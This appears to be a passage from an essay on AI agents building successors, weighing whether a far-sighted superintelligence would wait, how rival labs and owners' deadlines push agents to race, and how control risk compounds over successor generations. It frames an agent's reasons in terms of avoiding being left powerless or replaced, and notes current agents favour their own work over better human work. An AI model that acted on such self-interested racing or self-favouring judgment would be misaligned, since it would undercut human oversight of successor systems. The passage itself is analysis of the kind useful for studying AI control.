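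The commenter thinks a wise superintelligence would therefore wait. If the universe will last a trillion years, a delay of 1,000 years gives up a billionth of the future, so waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of ruining that future by more than one in a billion. An agent that cares about the distant future and has no rivals would have good reason to spend centuries checking its design.

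An agent with rivals might not wait. If it expects another company's AI to build a successor next year, waiting won't prevent the danger and may leave the agent powerless. Its owners may also want results this quarter and could replace it with a less patient agent. The race experiment involved people, but an agent would face the same incentives.

A successor may build a successor of its own, so controlling the first one isn't enough. If each generation has a 2% chance of producing a successor that nobody can control, the total risk over 30 generations is about 45%. If the risk starts at 2% and halves with each generation, the total is only about 4%. Which is more likely depends on whether agents' ability to check their successors improves faster than the successors become harder to check. A theorem can't settle this in general, and today's agents, which still prefer their own work to better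 human work, would be poor judges of what they build.
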